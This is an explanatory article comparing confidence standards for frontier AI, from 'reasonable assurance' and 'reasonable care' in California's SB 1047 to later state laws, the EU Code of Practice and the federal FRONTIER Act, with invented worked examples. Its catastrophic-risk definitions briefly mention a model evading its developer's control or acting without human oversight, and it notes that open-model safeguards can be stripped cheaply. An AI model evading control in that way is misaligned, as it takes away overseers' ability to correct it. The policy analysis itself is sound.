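# Confidence standards proposed for frontier AI, from reasonable assurance to quantitative guarantees

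## What a confidence standard asks a developer to show

A confidence standard sets how sure someone must be that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe before anyone may train, use or release it. Legislators, AI companies and researchers have proposed several such standards for the most capable systems. Some use phrases from law and accounting, such as "reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance". Others set a numerical limit on the chance of disaster, and the most ambitious would require something close to a mathematical proof.

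Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use computing power as a stand-in. *California Senate Bill 53*, enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether that threshold still identifies frontier models.

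Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, and definitions also differ on how large the harm must be. The Californian definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. It covers such harm only when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Some researchers use a much higher threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an influential definition that begins at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A developer could truthfully say that its model poses no catastrophic risk under that definition, even if the model does pose one under Californian law.

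Developers increasingly set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of tall buildings have since adopted it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a model cannot give useful help with some weapon. The evidence might be test results, expert opinion, records from real use or knowledge of the model's internal workings. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is usually where a critic should look first. Someone still has to decide how convincing a safety case must be, because the format does not set that standard.

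Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. When evidence is thin, a model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but can be released if the government must show that it is dangerous. Evidence about frontier AI is often thin, so this choice can matter more than the wording of the threshold.

### The questions any such rule must answer

A complete confidence standard specifies who must show what, to whom, with how much confidence, on what evidence, and before which step, as well as what happens if they fail. An older dispute about a nuclear reactor is a useful example of all these elements, partly because the two sides disagreed about how much confidence was required.

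AmerGen, which ran the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, wanted to extend its operating licence by twenty years beyond April 2009. The steel shell around the reactor had corroded where damp sand lay against it. Under federal regulations, AmerGen had to establish a maintenance programme that gave "reasonable assurance" that the shell would keep doing its job, and to persuade the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its licensing board that the programme did so. Local citizens' groups disputed AmerGen's schedule of ultrasonic measurements of the shell's thickness and asked the Commission to refuse the renewal.

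Those groups argued that reasonable assurance should mean 95% confidence that the steel would stay above its minimum thickness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected this in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), writing that reasonable assurance is "not quantified as equivalent to a 95% ...". It rests on technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. AmerGen had to show that compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, which in law ordinarily means that the claim is more likely true than not.

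Under the ruling, AmerGen had to show that it was *more likely than not* that there was *reasonable assurance* the shell would hold. This was less demanding than "reasonable assurance" suggests on its own, but more demanding than the near coin toss that "more likely than not" suggests.

AI rules can include some parts of a confidence standard and omit others. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model, and they face civil penalties for violations. The law therefore specifies who must show what, to whom and when, and the consequences of failing to do so. But it works as a disclosure law because it sets no level of confidence that the assessments must reach.

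The step at which a developer must meet the standard usually gets too little attention. American nuclear regulators long worked in two stages. They granted a construction permit on reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could run at that site without undue risk, and they left the definitive safety finding until the owner applied to operate it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that practice in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Waiting makes sense for a reactor, since a half-built one without fuel cannot expose anyone to radiation. It makes less sense for an AI model, which staff can use and thieves can copy before its release.

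Feakins and colleagues make the related complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the case. On that view, a standard that applies only at release comes too late for developers to gather much of the evidence it requires.

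### Confidence and risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that people accept. Confidence is how sure they are that the risk is no larger. People run the two together constantly, and a pair of statements about the chance of a catastrophe in a given year helps to pull them apart:

- "at most 1 in 10,000 a year, held with 95% confidence"
- "at most 1 in 100, held with 99.9% confidence"

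The 1-in-10,000 statement has the lower limit on risk, and the 1-in-100 statement has the higher confidence. Neither is simply stricter, because a developer can meet either one and fail the other. (Confidence here means degree of belief; the statistician's "confidence interval" is a slightly different thing.)

A hypothetical developer, Alder, is 96% sure that its model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. It sees a 4% chance that the safeguards have an undiscovered fault, in which case the risk is 1 in 10. Alder satisfies the 1-in-10,000 statement but badly fails the 1-in-100 statement, because it is only 96% sure that the risk is below 1 in 100. A rival, Birch, is 99.95% sure that its own model's risk is 1 in 1,000, so it satisfies the 1-in-100 statement but fails the 1-in-10,000 statement.

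Which model is more dangerous? One can weight each possibility by how likely it is and add up:

- Alder: 0.96 × 1/100,000 + 0.04 × 1/10 ≈ 0.4%, or about 1 in 250.
- Birch: 0.9995 × 1/1,000 + 0.0005 × 1 ≈ 0.15%, or about 1 in 670, even if the leftover 0.05% meant certain catastrophe.

Alder meets the limit that looks tighter but has the riskier model, though that ranking depends on how bad the hidden fault is. If the fault would raise Alder's risk only to 1 in 50, Alder's total risk drops to roughly 1 in 1,200 and Birch's model becomes the more dangerous one. Alder still fails the 1-in-100 statement. A limit with a confidence level restricts how much probability may lie beyond the limit, but not how far beyond it the risk could be.

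Setting the tolerance is separate from measuring the risk. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk, the risk left after every precaution, they will tolerate. A designated "risk owner" then accepts that risk or spends more on reducing it. British regulators use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI partly because the usual calculation from probability and severity fails for existential catastrophe. If the severity is infinite, even a negligible probability is too much. The principle gives developers a stopping point but doesn't specify how sure they must be about the risk that remains.

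### Four kinds of confidence

"We are confident that the system is safe" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

A confidence standard can be a legal judgement expressed in words. The federal rule on reactors, *Issuance of operating license* in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, lets the Commission license a plant if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. According to the American Nuclear Society, neither the Atomic Energy Act, nor the Commission, nor the courts have ever concretely defined "adequate protection", a related phrase in nuclear law, and they left it open on purpose so that the Commission could decide case by case. Officials can apply such wording to unforeseen facts, but an applicant cannot be certain beforehand that it has done enough, and an outsider has trouble checking the decision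 afterwards.

Confidence can also be a professional's opinion after an audit, which is where the term "reasonable assurance" comes from. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), defines it as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Auditors call a weaker grade "limited assurance". US nuclear licensing also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance", and early drafts of California's SB 1047 brought it into AI policy.

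Accountants define assurance slightly differently for work other than financial audits, and that work is closer to what an AI auditor would do. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, the international board that sets auditing standards, bases its definition on "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review contains a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances of the engagement". Limited assurance allows a higher risk. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) keeps both definitions unchanged.

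In the auditor's report, reasonable assurance supports a positive conclusion (the information is in order), while limited assurance supports a negative one (nothing came to light to suggest that it is not), as ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains. If an auditor can reach neither grade and a conclusion with reservations would not be enough, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or resign where the law allows it. The IAASB adds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, a position similar to that of the nuclear commissioners.

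The term "reasonable assurance" is easier to apply to AI than the auditing practice behind it. An auditor compares a statement with agreed criteria, and the IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. Frontier AI does not yet have settled industry standards that would supply those criteria. Auditors also avoid the kind of forecast that AI safety requires, such as the claim that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Under the IFAC standard, a clean opinion on a company's accounts is no assurance that the company will survive.

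Under a third kind of standard, the developer gives a probability. People can compare probabilities, combine them and, for common events, check them against what happened. Catastrophes are too rare for that last check, so readers can't tell from a figure of 1 in 10,000 alone whether it is based on years of failure data or one person's hunch.

Finally, a mathematician can be confident because a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. If the proof is correct and the assumptions hold, the conclusion is certain, not just 95% likely. The only doubt is whether the assumptions describe the real system and the world around it, which is a lot to assume for a frontier model.

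### An invented test of 3,000 attempts

Each standard below is applied to the same invented example. A developer has built a frontier model with safeguards against misuse and wants to release it. Expert testers make 3,000 attempts to get prohibited help with a biological weapon from the safeguarded model, and none succeeds.

This is good evidence, of the sort that Lee and colleagues class as empirical. It directly shows that these testers failed, but the developer needs a long argument to get from there to "Releasing this model will not lead to a catastrophe." Real attackers may have more patience than the testers, or a trick that none of them tried. The 3,000 attempts may be 3,000 different ideas, or 30 ideas reworded slightly. Whoever scored the answers may have missed partial help that an expert could piece together. The developer may also fine-tune the model or change its safeguards after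 the test, and then the public gets a system that nobody tested in quite that form. Even if none of this goes wrong, the true success rate could be small rather than zero after 3,000 failures, and it takes statistics to work out how small.

Other gaps favour the developer. An attacker who gets a prohibited answer still has to make the weapon and use it, so a successful attempt to get one is far more likely than 50 deaths. Under the Californian definition, an answer does not count towards catastrophic risk if the information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. However, the testers looked at only one of the three routes to catastrophe in that definition, so their result would be the same for a model that could mount a devastating cyberattack.

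## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care in California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to the largest AI models and put duties on their developers both before training and before release. Its confidence standard changed twice over the next six months. Developers first had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability, then to "provide reasonable assurance" against one, and finally to take "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no court decided what these phrases required of an AI company. People debated them in letters, committee papers and blog posts, some of which misdescribed the text.

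### Excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability

Under the draft of 20 March, developers had to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that this meant being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

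A capability was hazardous if it made one of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- any other threat of comparable severity

The developer also had to leave a safety margin and count abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Taken literally, the standard required developers to rule out even the possibility that a model might come close to being dangerous, and only the word "reasonably" softened this requirement.

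A developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could order the model shut down or deleted only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

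The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained in April that developers would have to do all this "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". It called the determination "effectively impossible" in its letter, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024). The timing was a problem because developers cannot test a model before it exists.

But a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model against theft, could shut it down, and wrote and followed a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could now make the determination. The bill prohibited training only if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms. A developer that honestly but wrongly declared its model safe stayed in compliance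 if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties.

### Reasonable assurance

The 5 June amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) introduced the phrase, requiring a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The amendment also added a one-line definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". By then the determination had been renamed the "limited duty exemption", because a developer that made it was exempt from many of the bill's other duties.

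The definition did not require 100% confidence, or the near-100% that people treat as certainty in daily life, but it set no minimum. A developer could not tell from it whether 90% would be enough, or 70%. A court might have adopted the auditors' meaning of "reasonable assurance", though the definition did not mention it.

The one practical way for a developer to support the claim before training was to show that the planned model would be no more capable in general than an existing model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another model with an exemption. That might work for a company repeating what others had done, but it would not help one trying to build the most capable model in the world.

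The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) on a "perpetual catch-22". CalChamber argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had made a determination that required testing. This was wrong about the 5 June text, under which a developer "may" seek the exemption and could otherwise train with safeguards in place. The committee still thought it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models from the bill's main duties. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

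From then on, the bill required every covered developer to write a protocol before training. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm", and specify tests that would be enough to support that claim. Developers had to send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division and, from 2028, get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The maximum fines stayed the same.

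This amendment introduced a duty that depended on how much risk a model posed, whereas the earlier exemption had depended on what the model could do. A very capable model with good safeguards may pose little risk. This change got less attention than the word "assurance". The bill now had a risk tolerance ("unreasonable risk") and a separate level of confidence ("reasonable assurance"), with no number for either.

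### The dispute over proving safety

Many opponents described the bill as far stricter than it was. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* said that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders versus bombs* that no AI developer could ensure that nobody would use its model to cause harm on the scale the bill described. CalChamber (2024) objected in August to liability for failing to foresee and block "any and all conceivable uses". It also told its members that the bill required a positive safety determination before training, though the Assembly committee had removed that requirement about seven weeks earlier.

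Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) opposed the bill in a letter. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a reply from the think tank Brookings, agrees with them that it is "virtually impossible" to prove every possible use of a frontier model safe, but points out that the bill did not ask for that. When the letter appeared, the standard was reasonable assurance, which under the bill's text already did not require full or practical certainty. Brookings thought the misreading had probably helped to get the standard removed.

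Brookings was right about the text, but the critics had a better argument available, that developers might be unable to meet even a standard well short of certainty. Brookings conceded that it is difficult to find out everything a large language model can do, and that good methods for doing so were still developing. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats made the point more forcefully, calling the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill relied on "significantly underdeveloped". If the best available tests could not justify even 80% confidence about some danger, a generous definition of reasonable assurance would not have helped the developer much.

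A developer could probably have given reasonable assurance for a model weaker than those already in wide use, but would have struggled to give it for one that showed early signs of being able to help build a weapon. Supporters of the bill could argue that the standard was meant to have this effect, since a developer that cannot find out whether such a model is dangerous has good reason to wait.

The penalty of perjury made the dispute angrier. Brookings reports that Y Combinator, a prominent investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In California, however, perjury means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an executive who sincerely overestimated a model's safety would not have committed perjury. As Wiener put it, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings did acknowledge a narrower worry, that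 an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a company anyway.

### The August amendments

Wiener announced the switch to reasonable care on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The new wording would make it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

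The amendments to the bill were also partly a response to industry pressure. On 23 July the AI company Anthropic had proposed changes to the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing rules before any harm. Wiener told the news site TechCrunch that he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

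The California Legislature's final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required developers to write a protocol before training, but the protocol now had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

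The bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division or the penalty of perjury. Developers would instead publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, and let the Attorney General see the full versions on request. A senior officer would also sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first release, and then every year. Outside audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

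Fines now applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the first fine could be at most $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that the bill counted as a critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions.

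One clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention care, so on its face it applied even to a developer that had taken every sensible precaution. The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the prohibition before any harm occurred. According to Calvin, though, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he described as "high but reachable".

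### What the two standards ask about

Reasonable assurance depends on the evidence a developer has when it acts. A developer whose evidence does not support its safety claim fails the standard, however hard it worked to collect that evidence. Under reasonable care, a court judges the developer's conduct by comparing it with what a reasonable company would have done in its place, usually after someone has been hurt. California's general negligence law, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care balances costs against benefits, so a developer need not take a precaution that costs far more than it is worth.

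The hypothetical developer whose expert testers tried and failed 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon would have fared differently under each version of the bill.

Under the 5 June text, the result would hardly have helped the developer get an exemption. The testers attacked a model with its safeguards on, but the exemption depended on the model's hazardous capabilities after possible modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to explain it once those safeguards are gone. For biological weapons only, the result would have been more useful for the alternative route, in which the developer gave reasonable assurance that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk.

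The version that came out of the Assembly committee added another difficulty by requiring the protocol to name sufficient tests before training began. The developer would have had to commit in advance to something like 3,000 expert attempts. This would prevent a company from choosing its test after seeing the results, but testers often learn what to look for only once they have a model in front of them. Calvin gives that as the reason the August amendments required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training.

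Under reasonable care, a court would look at how the developer arrived at its 3,000 failures. Suppose one company, Cedar, pays biologists for three months to invent new attacks, while another, Elm, uses a script to reword 30 old attacks over a weekend. Cedar does better under both standards because its conduct was more careful and its evidence is better.

The two standards give different results if Cedar's biologists conclude that a patient group might still succeed and that no known test would settle the matter. Cedar has arguably taken reasonable care, because it has done everything a sensible developer could do, but it lacks reasonable assurance. Elm meets neither standard, but under the August text it would pay no fine unless its carelessness caused harm or an imminent threat. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty without waiting for either.

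Brookings notes that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. If a company publishes its model for anyone to download, 3,000 failed attempts against the safeguarded version are therefore weak evidence about the version people could end up using. Brookings thought a jury might well find that unrestricted release of a model with dangerous capabilities was not reasonable care.

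### When the whole industry is careless

A developer may also do what its competitors do when none of them does enough. Suppose every large AI company gives its testers only two weeks with a new model because releases are frequent, even though attackers can spend months on it. One company follows this custom, records its 3,000 failures in those two weeks, and releases the model.

Under reasonable assurance, a developer cannot defend itself by pointing to industry custom, because other companies' habits are not evidence that an attack will fail in the third month. The June drafts did require developers to take account of industry best practices, but in addition to providing assurance.

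Under reasonable care, the custom helps the developer without settling the case. The final bill listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". The company's two weeks of testing were comparable to the rest of the industry's, which counts in its favour. The court could still find the whole industry careless, especially if a longer test would have been a small burden compared with the harm it might have prevented.

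Industry custom protects a developer best before a disaster, when enforcement could still prevent the harm. At that stage, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that ordinary industry practice was wrongful and threatened irreparable injury. After a disaster, a jury would probably give little weight to the defence that every developer tested for only two weeks.

Comparison with other developers can also raise standards. If one company moves to three months of testing, its competitors' two weeks begin to look inferior. But the bill did not require any developer to raise its standards first.

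### Whether the change weakened the bill

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" and counted the switch from reasonable assurance among the bill's compromises. Brookings also thought reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers. TechCrunch used the word "weakens" in its headline. A week before the amendments, four prominent professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had described the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), so anyone who agreed with them had reason to worry about a looser version.

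Others thought the new wording mainly made the bill clearer. Calvin said it brought the bill into line with existing tort law. Alongside its criticism, Brookings similarly argued that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care, so the bill largely spelled out what that duty meant for frontier AI, and that courts could draw on hundreds of years of precedent. It concluded that the overall result was "likely less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

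Some opponents thought little had changed. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". The trade association NetChoice then attacked the duty of reasonable care itself. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quotes eight members of Congress, who wrote that it is "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". Critics had said nearly the same about reasonable assurance, which suggests that the wording was never their main objection.

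Much of the weakening came from the other big August amendment, which limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Brookings considered this the most significant change to the bill, and Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for the aftermath of a catastrophe. If the legislature had kept reasonable assurance but limited fines in the same way, a developer with poor evidence would still have had little to fear until something went wrong.

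But besides clarifying the standard, the new wording lowered it for a developer in Cedar's position, one that has worked carefully and still does not know whether its model is safe. This is common at the frontier, where methods for finding dangerous capabilities are immature. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have caught some of these cases, but the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. The gain in legal certainty is also easy to overstate, because centuries of negligence cases give courts much less guidance on how many experts should attack an AI model, or for how long, than on whether a driver or surgeon was careless.

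### The veto

The Senate gave the bill final approval on 29 August by 29 votes to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using that system in a high-risk setting. He did not discuss reasonable assurance or reasonable care. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, though by then the bill's largest fines mostly applied only after harm had occurred.

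After the veto, AI developers still owed a duty of reasonable care under California's general negligence law and could be sued if their carelessness injured someone. The veto spared them the bill's requirements for written protocols and outside audits, which the Attorney General would have had the power to enforce. California's 2025 law later restored some of the bill's disclosure requirements.

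## Acceptable, adequate and imminent risk in laws and bills since 2025

After the veto of SB 1047, American states passed frontier AI laws that mostly require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. A European code of practice has developers judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Bills in the US Congress go further and would let the federal government stop a model, but the same model can be allowed under one bill and stopped under another. Depending on the bill, the developer would have to show that the model's benefits outweigh its risks or that it meets an official standard, or the government would have to show that danger is imminent.

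### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to one of the harms the law lists. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. The developer judges which risks are "material" and whether its safeguards are adequate. A company that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it has complied, even if most experts would have chosen a stricter one.

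To win a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, the Attorney General must show that the developer failed in one of its duties, for instance by ignoring its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This reasonableness requirement is the closest thing in SB 53 to a confidence standard. A developer needs reasonable grounds to say that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but if it admits that it doesn't know, it has little to justify and can still release the model.

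SB 53 also uses the word "imminent", but only to set a shorter reporting deadline. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't give that authority any new power to switch the model off.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as the final SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The amended Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but it no longer sets a level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

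Because the wording is so open, much depends on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must comply another way.

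Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are "acceptable". The developer writes its own criteria for this. It divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do, and says which tiers it will accept and why. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as tests that miss a capability or safeguards that work less well than expected.

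The developer therefore has to make a positive finding before it proceeds and explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. In California, by contrast, a developer can publish a worrying assessment and release the model anyway. The safety margin also makes the code one of the few texts that deal with confidence as well as risk, since a developer that is less sure of its tests should leave a wider margin. But the code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, or how sure the developer must be that it is wide enough.

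Two companies could follow the code carefully and reach opposite decisions about similar models. One might refuse to release a model that gives a trained biologist any noticeable help, while the other might release it as long as a novice still can't use it to make a weapon. The AI Office can question either company's reasoning, but it has no common threshold to hold them to.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

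The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give "acceptable" a more specific meaning. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The legislation tracker LegiScan lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies the test must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk. The Act defines catastrophes much as California does, with the same 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds for a single incident. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, left out "single incident", as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so ten separate incidents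 that each killed ten people could count as a catastrophe under that draft but not under the FRONTIER Act.

Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, would apply the benefits test. A developer would need to retain one only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to a favourable account by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the developer would pick its own verifier, which would see internal records and report every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the verifier recommended improvements, it would later have to sign an opinion giving its "professional judgment" on whether the company's response was good enough.

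This resembles an audit but lacks the auditor's grades of assurance. The definition does not specify whether the verifier should be nearly certain that the benefits outweigh the risk or only think it likely. "Ensure" suggests near-certainty, but "anticipated" suggests a forecast. The bill allows regulations on the minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could settle the matter.

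A verifier does have reason to be careful. It can lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the test, unless it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Lawsuits are a smaller threat, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence".

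Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let the developer of a dangerous model weigh the costs and benefits and decide whether to release it, despite the developer's strong incentive to do so. ARI gave the bill credit for letting the government halt deployment, but the government would have to act after the developer had decided.

Trahan released an updated version in November without Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. They call it the least prescriptive of three serious bills then before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan may have changed the benefits test or the burden of proof, so both are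 best attributed to the July bill.

### How a large benefit can justify a large risk

The benefits test sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, with deaths and injuries counted in money, as regulators often do. Hazel, an invented company, has a model that brings society $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing the catastrophe. Rowan, a much smaller invented company, has a model that brings society $20 million of benefits a year and has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of causing it. The expected loss is the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by its probability.

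| | Hazel | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risk? | Yes | No |
| Is the risk below a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000? | No | Yes |

Hazel passes the benefits test even though its risk is 100 times the fixed limit. It would keep passing until its risk reached 1 in 50, when the expected loss would equal $20 billion. Rowan is 200 times less likely than Hazel to cause the catastrophe, but it fails the test because its model isn't useful enough.

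If the worst that Hazel's model could do was instead $1 billion of damage, just about enough to count as a catastrophe under the bill, its benefits would outweigh the loss even if the accident were certain to happen every year. A verifier that only compared benefits with losses could therefore approve the model. In practice it would presumably refuse to call that risk acceptable, and the instruction to consider probability and magnitude may give it room to refuse.

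Still, there are good reasons to count benefits. Drug regulators count them, so they can approve a cancer treatment despite severe side effects that would rule out a headache pill. A fixed risk limit would also block a model that slightly exceeded it, even if the model's main effect was to prevent disasters, for example by finding weaknesses in power grids before attackers did.

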